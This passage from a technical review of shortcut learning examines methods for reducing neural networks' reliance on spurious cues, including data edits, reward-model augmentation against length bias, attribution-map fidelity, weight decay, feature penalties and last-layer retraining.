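*UNMASK* did find overlap, because it has a language model write each suspected cue as a short program that can compare the two sentences. It keeps the cues that correlate with a label, then has another language model remove each one from real examples while preserving the correct answer. It counts a classifier as relying on a cue if removing the cue lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten cues found in MNLI, and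 RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

The edits were fairly reliable, with 94 of 100 checked examples keeping their correct label. However, the edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one cue.

*UNMASK* uses these edits only for testing. To reduce reliance on the cues, it gives more weight to real training examples that contradict them, and combines this with a method like the one in the last row of the table above. BERT's HANS score rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, though it varied by more than four points between runs. This result supports reweighting but doesn't show whether training on the edited text would have worked. The starting score was 6.6 points lower than Alavi's for the same type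 of model, so the two studies' final scores are not directly comparable.

Another approach mixes examples inside the network, which avoids the problem of writing correct sentences. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small model and treat the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to the shortcuts. They then mix the internal features z of each ordinary example with those of an exception that has the same label:

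z = (1 − λ) z(ordinary) + λ z(exception)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Unlike Mixup, the method leaves the label unchanged. Suppose the shortcut contributes +1 to the ordinary example and −1 to the exception, while the core feature contributes +1 to both. With λ = 0.25, the shortcut's contribution falls to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while the core feature's contribution stays at 1.

This method raised HANS scores by 4.4 to 6.6 points in eight larger models, including from 78.9% to 84.5% for T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters. With BERT-base, accuracy on a test set that breaks the MNLI shortcuts rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed about the same. The method doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but it requires real exceptions to mix in. If every example of a label contained the same cue, mixing two of them would leave the cue at full strength.

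### Reward models that prefer long answers

Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, which scores answers according to how much people would like them. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where someone has marked one as better. In a common version, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ to question x is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

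where r is the reward model's score. If the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by counting words. A language model trained on its scores may then learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Bold type, bullet points and stock phrases can become shortcuts in the same way.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, break these correlations by moving whole answers between questions. Each question keeps its own two answers and receives four more from two other randomly chosen questions. This adds fourteen new pairs:

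- In eight pairs, one of the question's own answers competes with an answer to another question. Its own answer always wins, even if it was the worse of the original two.
- In the other six, both answers belong to other questions, and the label is a tie.

Nobody has to identify the shortcuts, because each answer keeps its length, formatting and phrasing when it is paired with another question. In the eight added pairs with a winner, the longer answer wins half the time on average, since a question's own answers aren't longer overall than answers to other questions. The longer answer wins 80% of the time in the original pair, so across all nine pairs with a winner it wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 53%, of the time. The ties give length no advantage either.

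Liu and colleagues prove that this removes the causal effect of such features on the preference, but their proof relies on a simplified model of how preferences arise. A real network could learn to prefer on-topic answers to off-topic ones, and the longer answer when both are on topic. That rule would fit the added pairs perfectly and still exploit length in the original pairs, where the longer answer wins 80% of the time. The preference for length would also matter in practice, since a language model's answers are usually on topic. Some of the new labels may also be wrong. If a question asks for something dangerous, a refusal borrowed from another question could be better than the answer labeled as the winner.

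The augmented reward model still did better in Liu and colleagues' tests. Augmentation raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also trained a language model with each reward model. In a comparison that adjusts for answer length, the win rate was 33.5% with the standard reward model and 52.5% with the augmented one. Longer answers alone therefore can't easily explain the higher win rate, but neither accuracy nor win rate measures how much the reward model's scores still depend on length or format.

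*Crome*, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), edits answers instead of moving them. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and the method adds pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities. It also adds pairs labelled as ties, whose answers differ mainly in other ways. The added pairs can therefore compare two on-topic answers, which Liu and colleagues' new pairs never do. However, an edit meant to improve accuracy may also make the answer longer, and length would then still predict the preferred answer.

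*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that automatically finds answers the reward model scores wrongly and adds them to its training data. The paper presents the method as one that works alone or alongside others, and does not claim it is a universal solution.

Benchmark accuracy is a weak test of all three methods, because benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* searched RewardBench2, a later benchmark, and found that in some categories, length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answer was marked as better. A more direct test would be to add padding to an answer, or remove its bold type, and measure how much the reward model's score changes.

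## Can augmentation change a network's explanations without changing what it relies on?

Augmentation can probably change a network's attribution maps without changing what the network relies on, but the opposite case, in which reliance on a shortcut falls while the maps hardly change, is better documented. This matters because developers often check a repaired network by looking at a few maps. If the highlighted area has moved from the lake to the mallard, they may wrongly conclude that the network no longer relies on the lake. Several studies have found that augmentation alters the maps, but most did not measure reliance. Studies that measured both found that one often changed without the other.

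### How attribution maps are made

The simplest kind is a gradient map. For an image x and a class c, it gives each pixel i the value

mᵢ = |∂z_c / ∂xᵢ|

where z_c is the network's raw score for the class. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Measuring the effect of slight changes can be misleading. Suppose a network adds min(w, 1) to its score for "waterbird", where w is the amount of water in the picture. If w is 4, a little more or less water makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, but removing the lake would lower the score by 1. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two images. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Multiplying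 by 4 gives 1, which matches the effect of removing the lake.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on the last convolutional layer, where the network describes the image as a coarse grid. Each channel Aᵏ of that layer records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells of a channel to get a weight αₖ, then computes

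map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Suppose the grid has two cells, with the mallard in the left one and the lake in the right one. A bird channel has the values (2, 0) and a weight of 0.5, and a water channel has the values (0, 3) and a weight of 0.25. The map is then 1 on the mallard and 0.75 on the lake. In a real network, each cell of the last layer combines information from a large part of the image. The cell over the mallard may therefore contain information about the lake, and the map could highlight the bird when the evidence came from the water.

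### Plausibility and fidelity

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would mark as the relevant part of the image. It has fidelity, also called faithfulness, if the network's prediction depends on the highlighted parts. If a network recognises mallards by the lakes around them, a map that highlights the lake has high fidelity but low plausibility, while one that highlights the bird is plausible but has low fidelity.

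Measuring plausibility requires an outline of the object. One measure, importance mass, is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline. Another selects the map's highest-valued pixels, as many as the outline contains, and divides the area they share with the object by the total area the two cover.

To measure fidelity, researchers usually cover the image step by step, once starting with the most highlighted pixels and once with the least highlighted. With a faithful map, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, used a score of this kind:

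DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i of the n steps, starting with the most highlighted pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same, but starting with the least highlighted pixels. The cubed factor makes the early steps count most. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

Neither plausibility nor fidelity measures reliance on a shortcut. Plausibility depends only on where the map is bright, and a network that relies only on the lake can have maps with perfect fidelity.

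### Maps after augmented training

In *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025) trained one EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. They then trained three networks with each of seven augmentations, including CutMix, colour jitter, blur and random crops, and compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps on all 10,000 test images. For every augmentation, the median correlation between the augmented and unaugmented networks' maps was below 0.5, and for some images the correlation was negative. The maps agreed less on the top 5% of pixels than on the top 20%.

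Dorneles and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Most values were between 0 and 1, so they concluded that the predictions stayed fairly close. But the predicted class could easily change within that range. If one network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40% and the other gives the reverse, their top predictions differ, yet the divergence is only about 0.08.

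The experiment has no planted shortcut and no measure of reliance. It also lacks a second unaugmented network trained with a different random seed, so we can't tell how much the maps would have differed from a change of seed alone. Longer training may also explain part of the difference, because the augmented networks trained on 90,000 images in each of their 30 passes through the data, while the unaugmented one trained on 45,000.

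In *FMix* (2020), Harris, Marcu and colleagues summed the values in each Grad-CAM map and averaged the sums over the CIFAR-10 test set, using five networks per method. The average was 146 for standard augmentation, 162 with Mixup added and 131 with CutMix added. They take this as a sign that more features contribute to the decisions of networks trained with Mixup. The differences are larger than the variation between networks, but a sum doesn't show where in the image the values are high. It also depends on the scale of the network's scores unless each map is rescaled. The comparison didn't involve a shortcut either.

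Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, compared networks trained with augmentations like Mixup on how well their explanations agree with people (plausibility), how faithful the explanations are to the model (fidelity), and how many concepts a person can recognise in the network. None of these measures tests reliance on a known shortcut. According to Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, the study found that augmentation in training does affect interpretability.

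Tětková and Hansen instead changed the brightness, colour or position of ImageNet test photographs and measured how quickly a ResNet-50's maps and predictions changed. They divided the stability of the maps by the stability of the predictions, so a score below 1 means the maps were less stable. Gradient maps scored 0.47 for brightness and 0.13 for rotation, even after the researchers had rotated the original map to match. A network trained with a wide range of augmentations did no better on brightness than one trained only with crops, flips and random erasing. A single network's maps can therefore change a lot while its predictions change little.

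Guided backpropagation was the most stable method to changes in brightness, scoring about 1. But Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work in which it largely reconstructed the image regardless of the network, so its stability does not count in its favour.

### When the test itself favours one network

Tests that cover or rearrange parts of an image can give unfair comparisons between networks trained in different ways. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, give the example of a network that tells cats from trucks. If a tester covers a cat's ears with a large rectangle, the network may answer "truck" because of the rectangle's straight edges rather than the missing ears.

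They found the same effect in a common test of texture bias, which cuts an image into tiles and shuffles them. Shuffling destroys the overall shape, so researchers usually conclude that a network that still recognises the image must be using texture. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, networks trained without mixing images classified 13.5% of shuffled images correctly, compared with 42.3% for networks trained with CutMix. By this test, the CutMix networks rely far more on texture. But the two kinds of network behaved almost identically on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They chose the class of the texture in 26.0% and 23.7% of cases, and the class of the shape in 10.6% and 10.5%.

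The tile edges probably explain the discrepancy. On shuffled CIFAR-10 images, the networks trained without mixing wrongly predicted "truck", a class with strong horizontal and vertical edges, much more often. CutMix networks are trained on images with such edges, and their errors were much less concentrated in one class. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett found a similar bias when they covered parts of an image with black rectangles.

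Their examples are tests of shape bias and occlusion, but fidelity scores and occlusion maps also depend on covering pixels. If covered squares make one network more likely to predict "truck" and have no effect on another's predictions, their fidelity scores are not comparable. A higher score after CutMix could come from training on images with pasted rectangles.

### Changing the image or penalising the map

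Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on images with known shortcuts. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The task was to name the item of clothing. In separate versions of the dataset, the shortcut was a coloured square in the top left corner, the class of the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the shifted test set, it matched in only 10% of images, the rate expected by chance.

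They added one of four extra terms to the ordinary loss, each of which uses the outline of the clothing:

- "Sufficiency" trains the network to classify a copy that shows only the clothing on a plain background. This is a form of augmentation.
- "Uncertainty", also a form of augmentation, covers the clothing and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.
- "Invariance" penalises any part of the gradient map that lies outside the clothing.
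- "Alignment" rewards a gradient map that resembles the outline.

Sufficiency improved behaviour most clearly, raising accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The penalties on the map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the map's importance mass by up to 14 points. Augmentation therefore changed the network's behaviour more than the map penalties did, but changed its explanations less.

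Sufficiency worked best for the squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because a copy that keeps only the clothing contains neither. The gains were smaller and less regular for tints, which also cover the clothing and so remain in the copy. Uncertainty rarely helped. It sometimes made networks worse at classifying the shortcut alone, but often made them worse at recognising the clothing too.

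Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut, and subtracted the shortcut-only accuracy from the clothing-only accuracy. The sufficiency term increased this difference more reliably than any other single term. Part of the increase could be because the clothing-only test images look like the copies used in training. The shifted test set is better evidence because it contains complete images.

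Even 4.8 points is a modest gain for an exact edit of every training image, probably because the original images stayed in the training set, where the shortcut still predicted the label. Copies without a background barely weaken that link, as Chang and colleagues found with noise backgrounds. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose the strength of each extra term by its accuracy on the shifted test set, so all the reported gains may be slightly too high.

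The map penalties acted on the gradient, and plausibility improved most for gradient maps and their close relatives. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. If the networks had switched to the clothing, these methods should have shown the change too. A network's gradient on a shortcut can shrink while the network still relies on it. In the earlier example with min(w, 1), the gradient on the water is already zero, so penalizing it would have no effect, and the network could keep relying on the water.

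Fidelity did not track behaviour or plausibility. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, Sufficiency made the ResNet-18 more accurate under shift and more dependent on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of map. With the coloured square and all four terms combined, accuracy, clothing-only test results and plausibility all improved, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. The original network's maps had high fidelity because they correctly highlighted the square, an unwanted cue.

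A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet gave similar results, though it had less room for improvement. All these shortcuts are artificial. The researchers note that penalties may work better when the marked region has a firm causal basis.

### Better predictions without better maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion with medical images. They began by assuming that a network that generalises well will have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy.

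They first built a simple artificial task in which a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. Each training image had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. In the test images, the corners were swapped. The standard network relied on the box's position and got the test images completely wrong, with an AUC of 0 (guessing gives 0.5). Another network was trained only on images with the pixels outside the crosses randomly shuffled, so none contained an intact box. This augmentation let it generalise, but its maps still highlighted the box. This is probably because a box has straight edges, as crosses do, so the network's filters respond to it even though the network never learned to link a corner with a label.

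The other two tasks used chest X-rays. In one, the networks learned to detect enlarged hearts from data in which 90% of the sick patients came from one collection of X-rays, and the researchers tested them on data in which 90% came from another. The pneumonia task had the same design, but with two X-ray views instead of two collections. The table shows the AUC and the overlap between the gradient map and the region marked as relevant, averaged over ten networks. Overlaps are comparable only within a task because the marked regions differ in size.

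| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Surroundings shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's features for an image and for its shuffled copy. The adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the two sets of features. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the marked region.

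Shuffling the surroundings raised the AUC in both tasks without improving the overlap. In the pneumonia task, GradMask gave the best overlap, so someone choosing a network by its maps would have picked it, but its AUC was no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best AUC and a slightly lower overlap than standard training. The two measures agreed better in the heart task, where ActDiff and GradMask improved both.

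Once the correlation was reversed, the network ranked healthy patients above sick ones 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.20), which is strong evidence that it relied on the view. The rise to 0.56 is harder to interpret, because training on shuffled surroundings also lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50 when the data had no shortcut. These networks may have stopped using the view without learning to recognise pneumonia in a complete X-ray. Results also varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

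Viviano and colleagues note that their datasets were small and the distribution shifts were large. A shortcut may also lie inside the marked region, for example in the brightness of the lungs. A network's saliency map could then highlight only the marked region even if the network relied on effects of the hospital's equipment to diagnose patients.

### What makes a region light up

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, offer an explanation for why a network's explanation maps may not match what it relies on. They added a translucent watermark to some photographs of cats and dogs and trained three sets of networks, each on a different training set. In the first training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. Ideally, targeted augmentation would turn the first training set into the second,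 where the shortcut is still present but unrelated to the label.

Balancing the watermark across the classes during training changed the networks' behaviour. Networks trained with the watermark correlated with the class had an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.92 on images with the same correlation and 0.79 on images where the watermark was balanced. Networks trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both.

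The maps barely changed. In all three sets of networks, watermarked regions received about twice the image's average importance per pixel, while the same regions without a watermark received about the average. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the mapping method, and whether training had linked the watermark to the label explained 2 to 3%. Watermarks received the most importance in the networks trained without them.

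An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar pictures, so the maps may mainly reflect how conspicuous a region is. Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The networks learned the task equally well, but three of the five mapping methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same region without one. For one of the three, integrated gradients, this happened only in networks trained on watermarked images. Methods such as integrated gradients multiply by the pixel's value, which probably explains much of the reversal. A second experiment, with the lightness of whole images as the shortcut, gave similar results. Training on images whose lightness was correlated with their class lowered the AUROC on balanced images from 0.97 to 0.64, but did not notably change the share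 of importance that the maps gave to lightness.

A map can also legitimately highlight a cue that the network does not use to predict the label. Suppose the watermark adds brightness w to a pixel that also contains evidence s about the animal, so the pixel's value is x₁ = s + w. A neighbouring pixel shows only the watermark, so x₂ = w. The best score is x₁ − x₂ = s, which removes the watermark. A gradient map gives both pixels an importance of 1, so it highlights the watermark. But brightening the watermark changes both pixels equally and leaves the score the same, so the network's reliance on it is zero.

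The study did not test Grad-CAM, which Dorneles and colleagues and Harris and colleagues used. It also took the absolute value of every map, so the maps don't show whether a region counted for or against "dog". Maps that kept the sign might distinguish the two kinds of training better.

### Telling a changed map from changed reliance

An experiment can separate changes in explanations from changes in reliance by measuring both on the same images and including a control augmentation that alters the pictures but not the correlation between background and label. For Waterbirds, the real augmentation would paste each bird onto a random land or water scene. The control would paste it onto another scene of the same type as its original background, so a waterbird on a lake might move to the ocean. Both augmentations change the background equally often, but water still predicts "waterbird" after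 the control.

A second standard network trained with a different random seed would show how much maps and predictions vary by chance. All the networks should train for the same number of steps, and each version needs several runs. The table gives invented results to illustrate one possible outcome.

| Training | Share of map on the background | Predictions changed by the other habitat | Predictions changed by a new scene of the same habitat |
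|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 24% | 3% |
| Standard, new seed | 41% | 25% | 3% |
| Control: same habitat | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| Augmentation: either habitat | 24% | 5% | 2% |

Here, both augmentations shifted the maps from the background to the bird far more than changing the seed did, but only one reduced reliance. A developer who judged by the maps alone would have accepted both networks. If the last row instead had 44% in the map column and 5% in the next column, augmentation would have reduced reliance without changing the maps, as in the experiment with balanced watermarks.

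For a fair comparison, the maps should all explain the score of the correct class, since maps for different predictions can differ even if the networks use the same features. The test backgrounds should come from photographs that no network has seen, and they should be pasted with a different tool from the one used in training, so that no network benefits from having learned the tool's traces. It also helps to record both changed predictions and changes in score, with the score changes divided by the typical spread of each network's scores.

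## Do regularisation and retraining reach what augmentation leaves?

Regularisation and retraining can remove some of the reliance augmentation leaves, but mostly when the network has already learned the core feature or the developer can supply information about the shortcut. Weight decay, the most common kind of regularisation, doesn't need that information, but its effect on shortcuts is weak and inconsistent. Refitting only the final classifier takes little compute and works well on many pretrained networks, but it can't add a core feature the network never learned.

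Augmentation can leave a network heavily reliant on shortcuts that the edits miss. In an extension of the cat-and-dog experiment, Alavi put eight artificial shortcuts in the images and randomised only four. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four could contradict the label. Before the edits, the four randomised shortcuts had helped to outweigh the misleading ones.

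### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a network slightly at each training step. With a learning rate η and a decay strength λ, the update is

θ ← θ − η(∇L + 2λθ)

where θ is the list of weights and ∇L is the gradient of the training error. A weight that does little to reduce the error fades away. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a weight that serves a shortcut from one that serves the core feature.

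Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that weight decay can still make a network abandon a shortcut. They assume that a network can fit the training data in two ways, that relying on the shortcut takes larger weights than relying on the core feature, and that training reaches the shortcut solution first. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network arrives at the other solution. If the squared sizes of the two sets of weights are V_sc and V_st, this takes roughly

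T ≈ (1/(ηλ)) log(V_sc/V_st)

steps. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 3, that is about 11,000 steps.

The assumption that the shortcut solution has larger weights is doubtful. The paper defines it that way but elsewhere describes it as the smaller solution, to explain why training finds it first. In the earlier example, where the bird's shape contributes 3 and the background 4, the smallest weights that give every image a margin of 1 are 0.12 on the shape and 0.16 on the background. Using the shape alone takes a weight of 0.33, whose square is almost three times the sum of the other two squares, so weight decay would favour the shortcut here. The assumption is more plausible when the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut, because a network that follows the shortcut has to memorise them, which may take large weights.

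Truong and Truong tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders, one colour for each of the ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network with a decay strength of 0.1 and measured its accuracy on photographs without borders.

| Border matches the class in training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| Always | 10.2% |

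When the border always matched the class, the network did no better than chance. Weight decay did not push the network towards using the object.

They also varied the decay strength while keeping the border matched to the class 95% of the time. The ResNet-18 columns compare networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch of images.

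| Weight decay | Small network | ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | ResNet-18 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 58–69% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| Medium | 55–58% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Strong | 26–44% | 49.5% | 74.7% |

In one place, the paper puts the small network's peak of about 58% at medium decay, but these ranges put it at weak decay. Only the ResNet-18 results have the predicted peak in the middle. The timing prediction also failed, because the delay was not inversely proportional to the decay strength.

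Shrinking weights are also a poor sign that a network has dropped a shortcut. The squared size of the ResNet-18's weights fell 66% from its peak with batch normalisation and 67% with another kind of normalisation. Yet accuracy on images without borders was 78.1% with batch normalisation and only 50.5% with the other kind.

The results on more natural images are less encouraging. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at all six decay strengths, though this small network may never have learned to recognise birds well. On a celebrity-face task, where the label was smiling and the shortcut was blond hair, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute both results to the lack of a clear difference in weight size between the shortcut and core solutions. If they are right, weight decay will seldom help with shortcuts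 in ordinary photographs.

Weight decay also did not make up for incomplete editing in Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment with four shortcuts. When the edits covered three of them, worst-group accuracy was 20.5% with weight decay and 27.4% without it. When the edits covered all four but changed each image only half the time, it was 49.8% with weight decay and 71.6% without. The networks without weight decay also trained for longer and without crops or flips, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference. The second result fits the max-margin theory, in which editing only some of the images is enough.

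Weight decay was more useful against bad edits. In the linear simulation, one false accept in 1,000 examples ruined the classifier, but with an ℓ2 penalty of 0.01 it tolerated up to five, and with a penalty of 0.1 it tolerated up to 30.

### Penalties that treat features differently

A penalty can be more effective if it is stronger on suspect features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed several such penalties in a linear model with three kinds of input. The first kind is known causes of the label, such as an annotated bill shape. The other two, unnamed causes and shortcuts, come mixed together from a pretrained network, and the developer can't tell them apart.

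An ℓ2 penalty adds λ Σ wᵢβᵢ² to the training error, where βᵢ is the weight on feature i. The ordinary version sets every wᵢ to 1. A causal version sets wᵢ to 1 divided by the estimated probability that feature i causes the label, which penalises unlikely causes more heavily. An ℓ1 penalty uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

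Hong and colleagues show that an ℓ1 penalty can increase reliance on a shortcut. If a shortcut always agrees with an unnamed cause, the penalised model can keep the shortcut and drop the cause, since the penalty is the same for either. They also claim that the ordinary and causal ℓ2 penalties never increase the weight on a shortcut, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose the target equals a bird feature, a background feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both features have a variance of 1. With λ = 0.1, the best weights are as follows.

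| Penalty | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ordinary ℓ2 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Causal, with probabilities of 0.9 for the bird and 0.1 for the background | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Causal, with the two probabilities swapped | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The ordinary penalty spreads the weight over both features, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. This makes the classifier rely on the background when it didn't before. The causal penalty limits that reliance if the probabilities are right, but if they are wrong, the classifier relies mainly on the background. Hong and colleagues make the same point about poor estimates.

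They also work out when a penalty can eliminate a shortcut S = aC + bU, where C is a known cause and U is an unnamed one. If both causes raise the target and a and b are positive, their condition for ℓ1 reduces to a + b ≤ 1, while their condition for ordinary ℓ2 cannot hold. An ℓ1 penalty could therefore eliminate S = 0.3C + 0.4U but not S = 0.8C + 0.7U. In the second case, if each cause has a true weight of 1, giving S a weight of 1 lowers the weights needed on the causes to 0.2 and 0.3. The three weights then sum to 1.5 instead of 2, so the ℓ1 penalty is smaller when the model uses the shortcut.

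Another drawback of a strong penalty is that it also shrinks the weights on the unnamed causes. Hong and colleagues report from experiments on synthetic and real data that information about a shortcut can persist in correlated features, and that models still exploit it after regularisation. In a bird classifier, for example, a penalty could remove the weight on a "lake" feature while a correlated "reeds" feature takes its place.

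Other penalties use a label for the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses it to divide the training images into environments, such as birds on water and birds on land. It penalises the network if rescaling its output would reduce the error in any environment, which encourages features that predict the class equally well in all of them. In Alavi's runs, IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 66.7% on UrbanCars and from 74.1% to 77.1% on Waterbirds, but lowered it from 44.8% to 34.3% on CelebA. Alavi did not tune the strength of the penalty for each dataset, so other settings may work better.

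A network can also be made to ignore a shortcut by removing it from the internal features. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes one such method, P-ClArC. Within a single class, it compares the average features of images with the shortcut and images without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. The method then replaces the features a of every image with

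a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where z is the average for images without the shortcut. All images now have the same value along v, so the classifier can't use it.

Removing the direction v works well only if the core feature is at right angles to it. Suppose the first coordinate represents bird features and the second represents water, but v is estimated as (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing the estimated direction turns the evidence for a bird, (1, 0), into (0.64, −0.48), so the bird coordinate loses more than a third of its value. The estimate is more likely to mix the two features when it is based on few images. A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the features in place and penalises the network's sensitivity to changes along v.

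### Is the fault in the features or in the final classifier?

The last layer of a typical image network is a linear classifier that works on the network's internal features. In last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues refit this classifier on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.

Suppose a network has one feature for bird type and one for water, and standard training has given them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land has the features (1, −1) and scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining the weights on a balanced set, where water does not predict the label, might change them to 3 and 0, and the same bird would then score 3. But if the network has no feature that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, retraining the weights can't correct the error.

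Alavi combined this idea with augmentation by refitting the last layer on exactly edited images, which requires no group labels. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the resulting networks with that of networks fully retrained on such images.

| Benchmark | Pretrained on ImageNet? | Standard training | Edited images, last layer only | Edited images, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
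| Waterbirds with watermarks | Yes | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| UrbanCars | Yes | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | No | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

Retraining only the last layer gave the pretrained networks most of the benefit, so they must already have had useful features for birds and cars. Full retraining added a further 2.5 to 6.3 points. On Waterbirds, it also reduced the share of predictions that changed with the background from 3.4% to 1.5%.

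For the networks trained from scratch, refitting the last layer was not enough, and the results varied widely between runs. Alavi concludes that these networks had never learned to tell cats from dogs, and another result supports this. When Alavi fitted the last layer on images in which all four shortcuts were random, worst-group accuracy was 43.6%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. Retraining every layer on edited images reached 71.3%, so the photographs contained enough evidence to do much better.

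The contrast suggests that pretraining matters, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The one on watermarked birds used a ResNet-50 and data with two shortcuts, while the one on cats and dogs used a ResNet-18 and data with four. Training the ResNet-50 from scratch on the same birds would be a fairer test of pretraining. A developer can retrain only the last layer first, which took about one minute on Waterbirds compared with ten for full retraining, and then retrain the rest if the network still relies heavily on shortcuts.

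### Group labels or edited images?

Exact edits require someone to name the shortcut and be able to change it in any image. Methods that use group labels require someone to record the shortcut's value for many images, but not to edit it.

Group DRO needs these labels for the whole training set. It keeps a weight for each group and at each step multiplies it by exp(η × the group's current error), so that groups with high errors count for more. With η = 0.01, if one group's error stays at 2.0 and another's at 0.1, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of 6.7 in 100 steps. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. It needs group labels only on validation images, to choose the best version. Last-layer retraining also needs them only on held-out images, but uses them to fit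 the new classifier.

Alavi compared these methods with exact edits on the same networks. The figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with watermarks | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.1% | 66.5% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| JTT | Validation | 80.6% | 83.1% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
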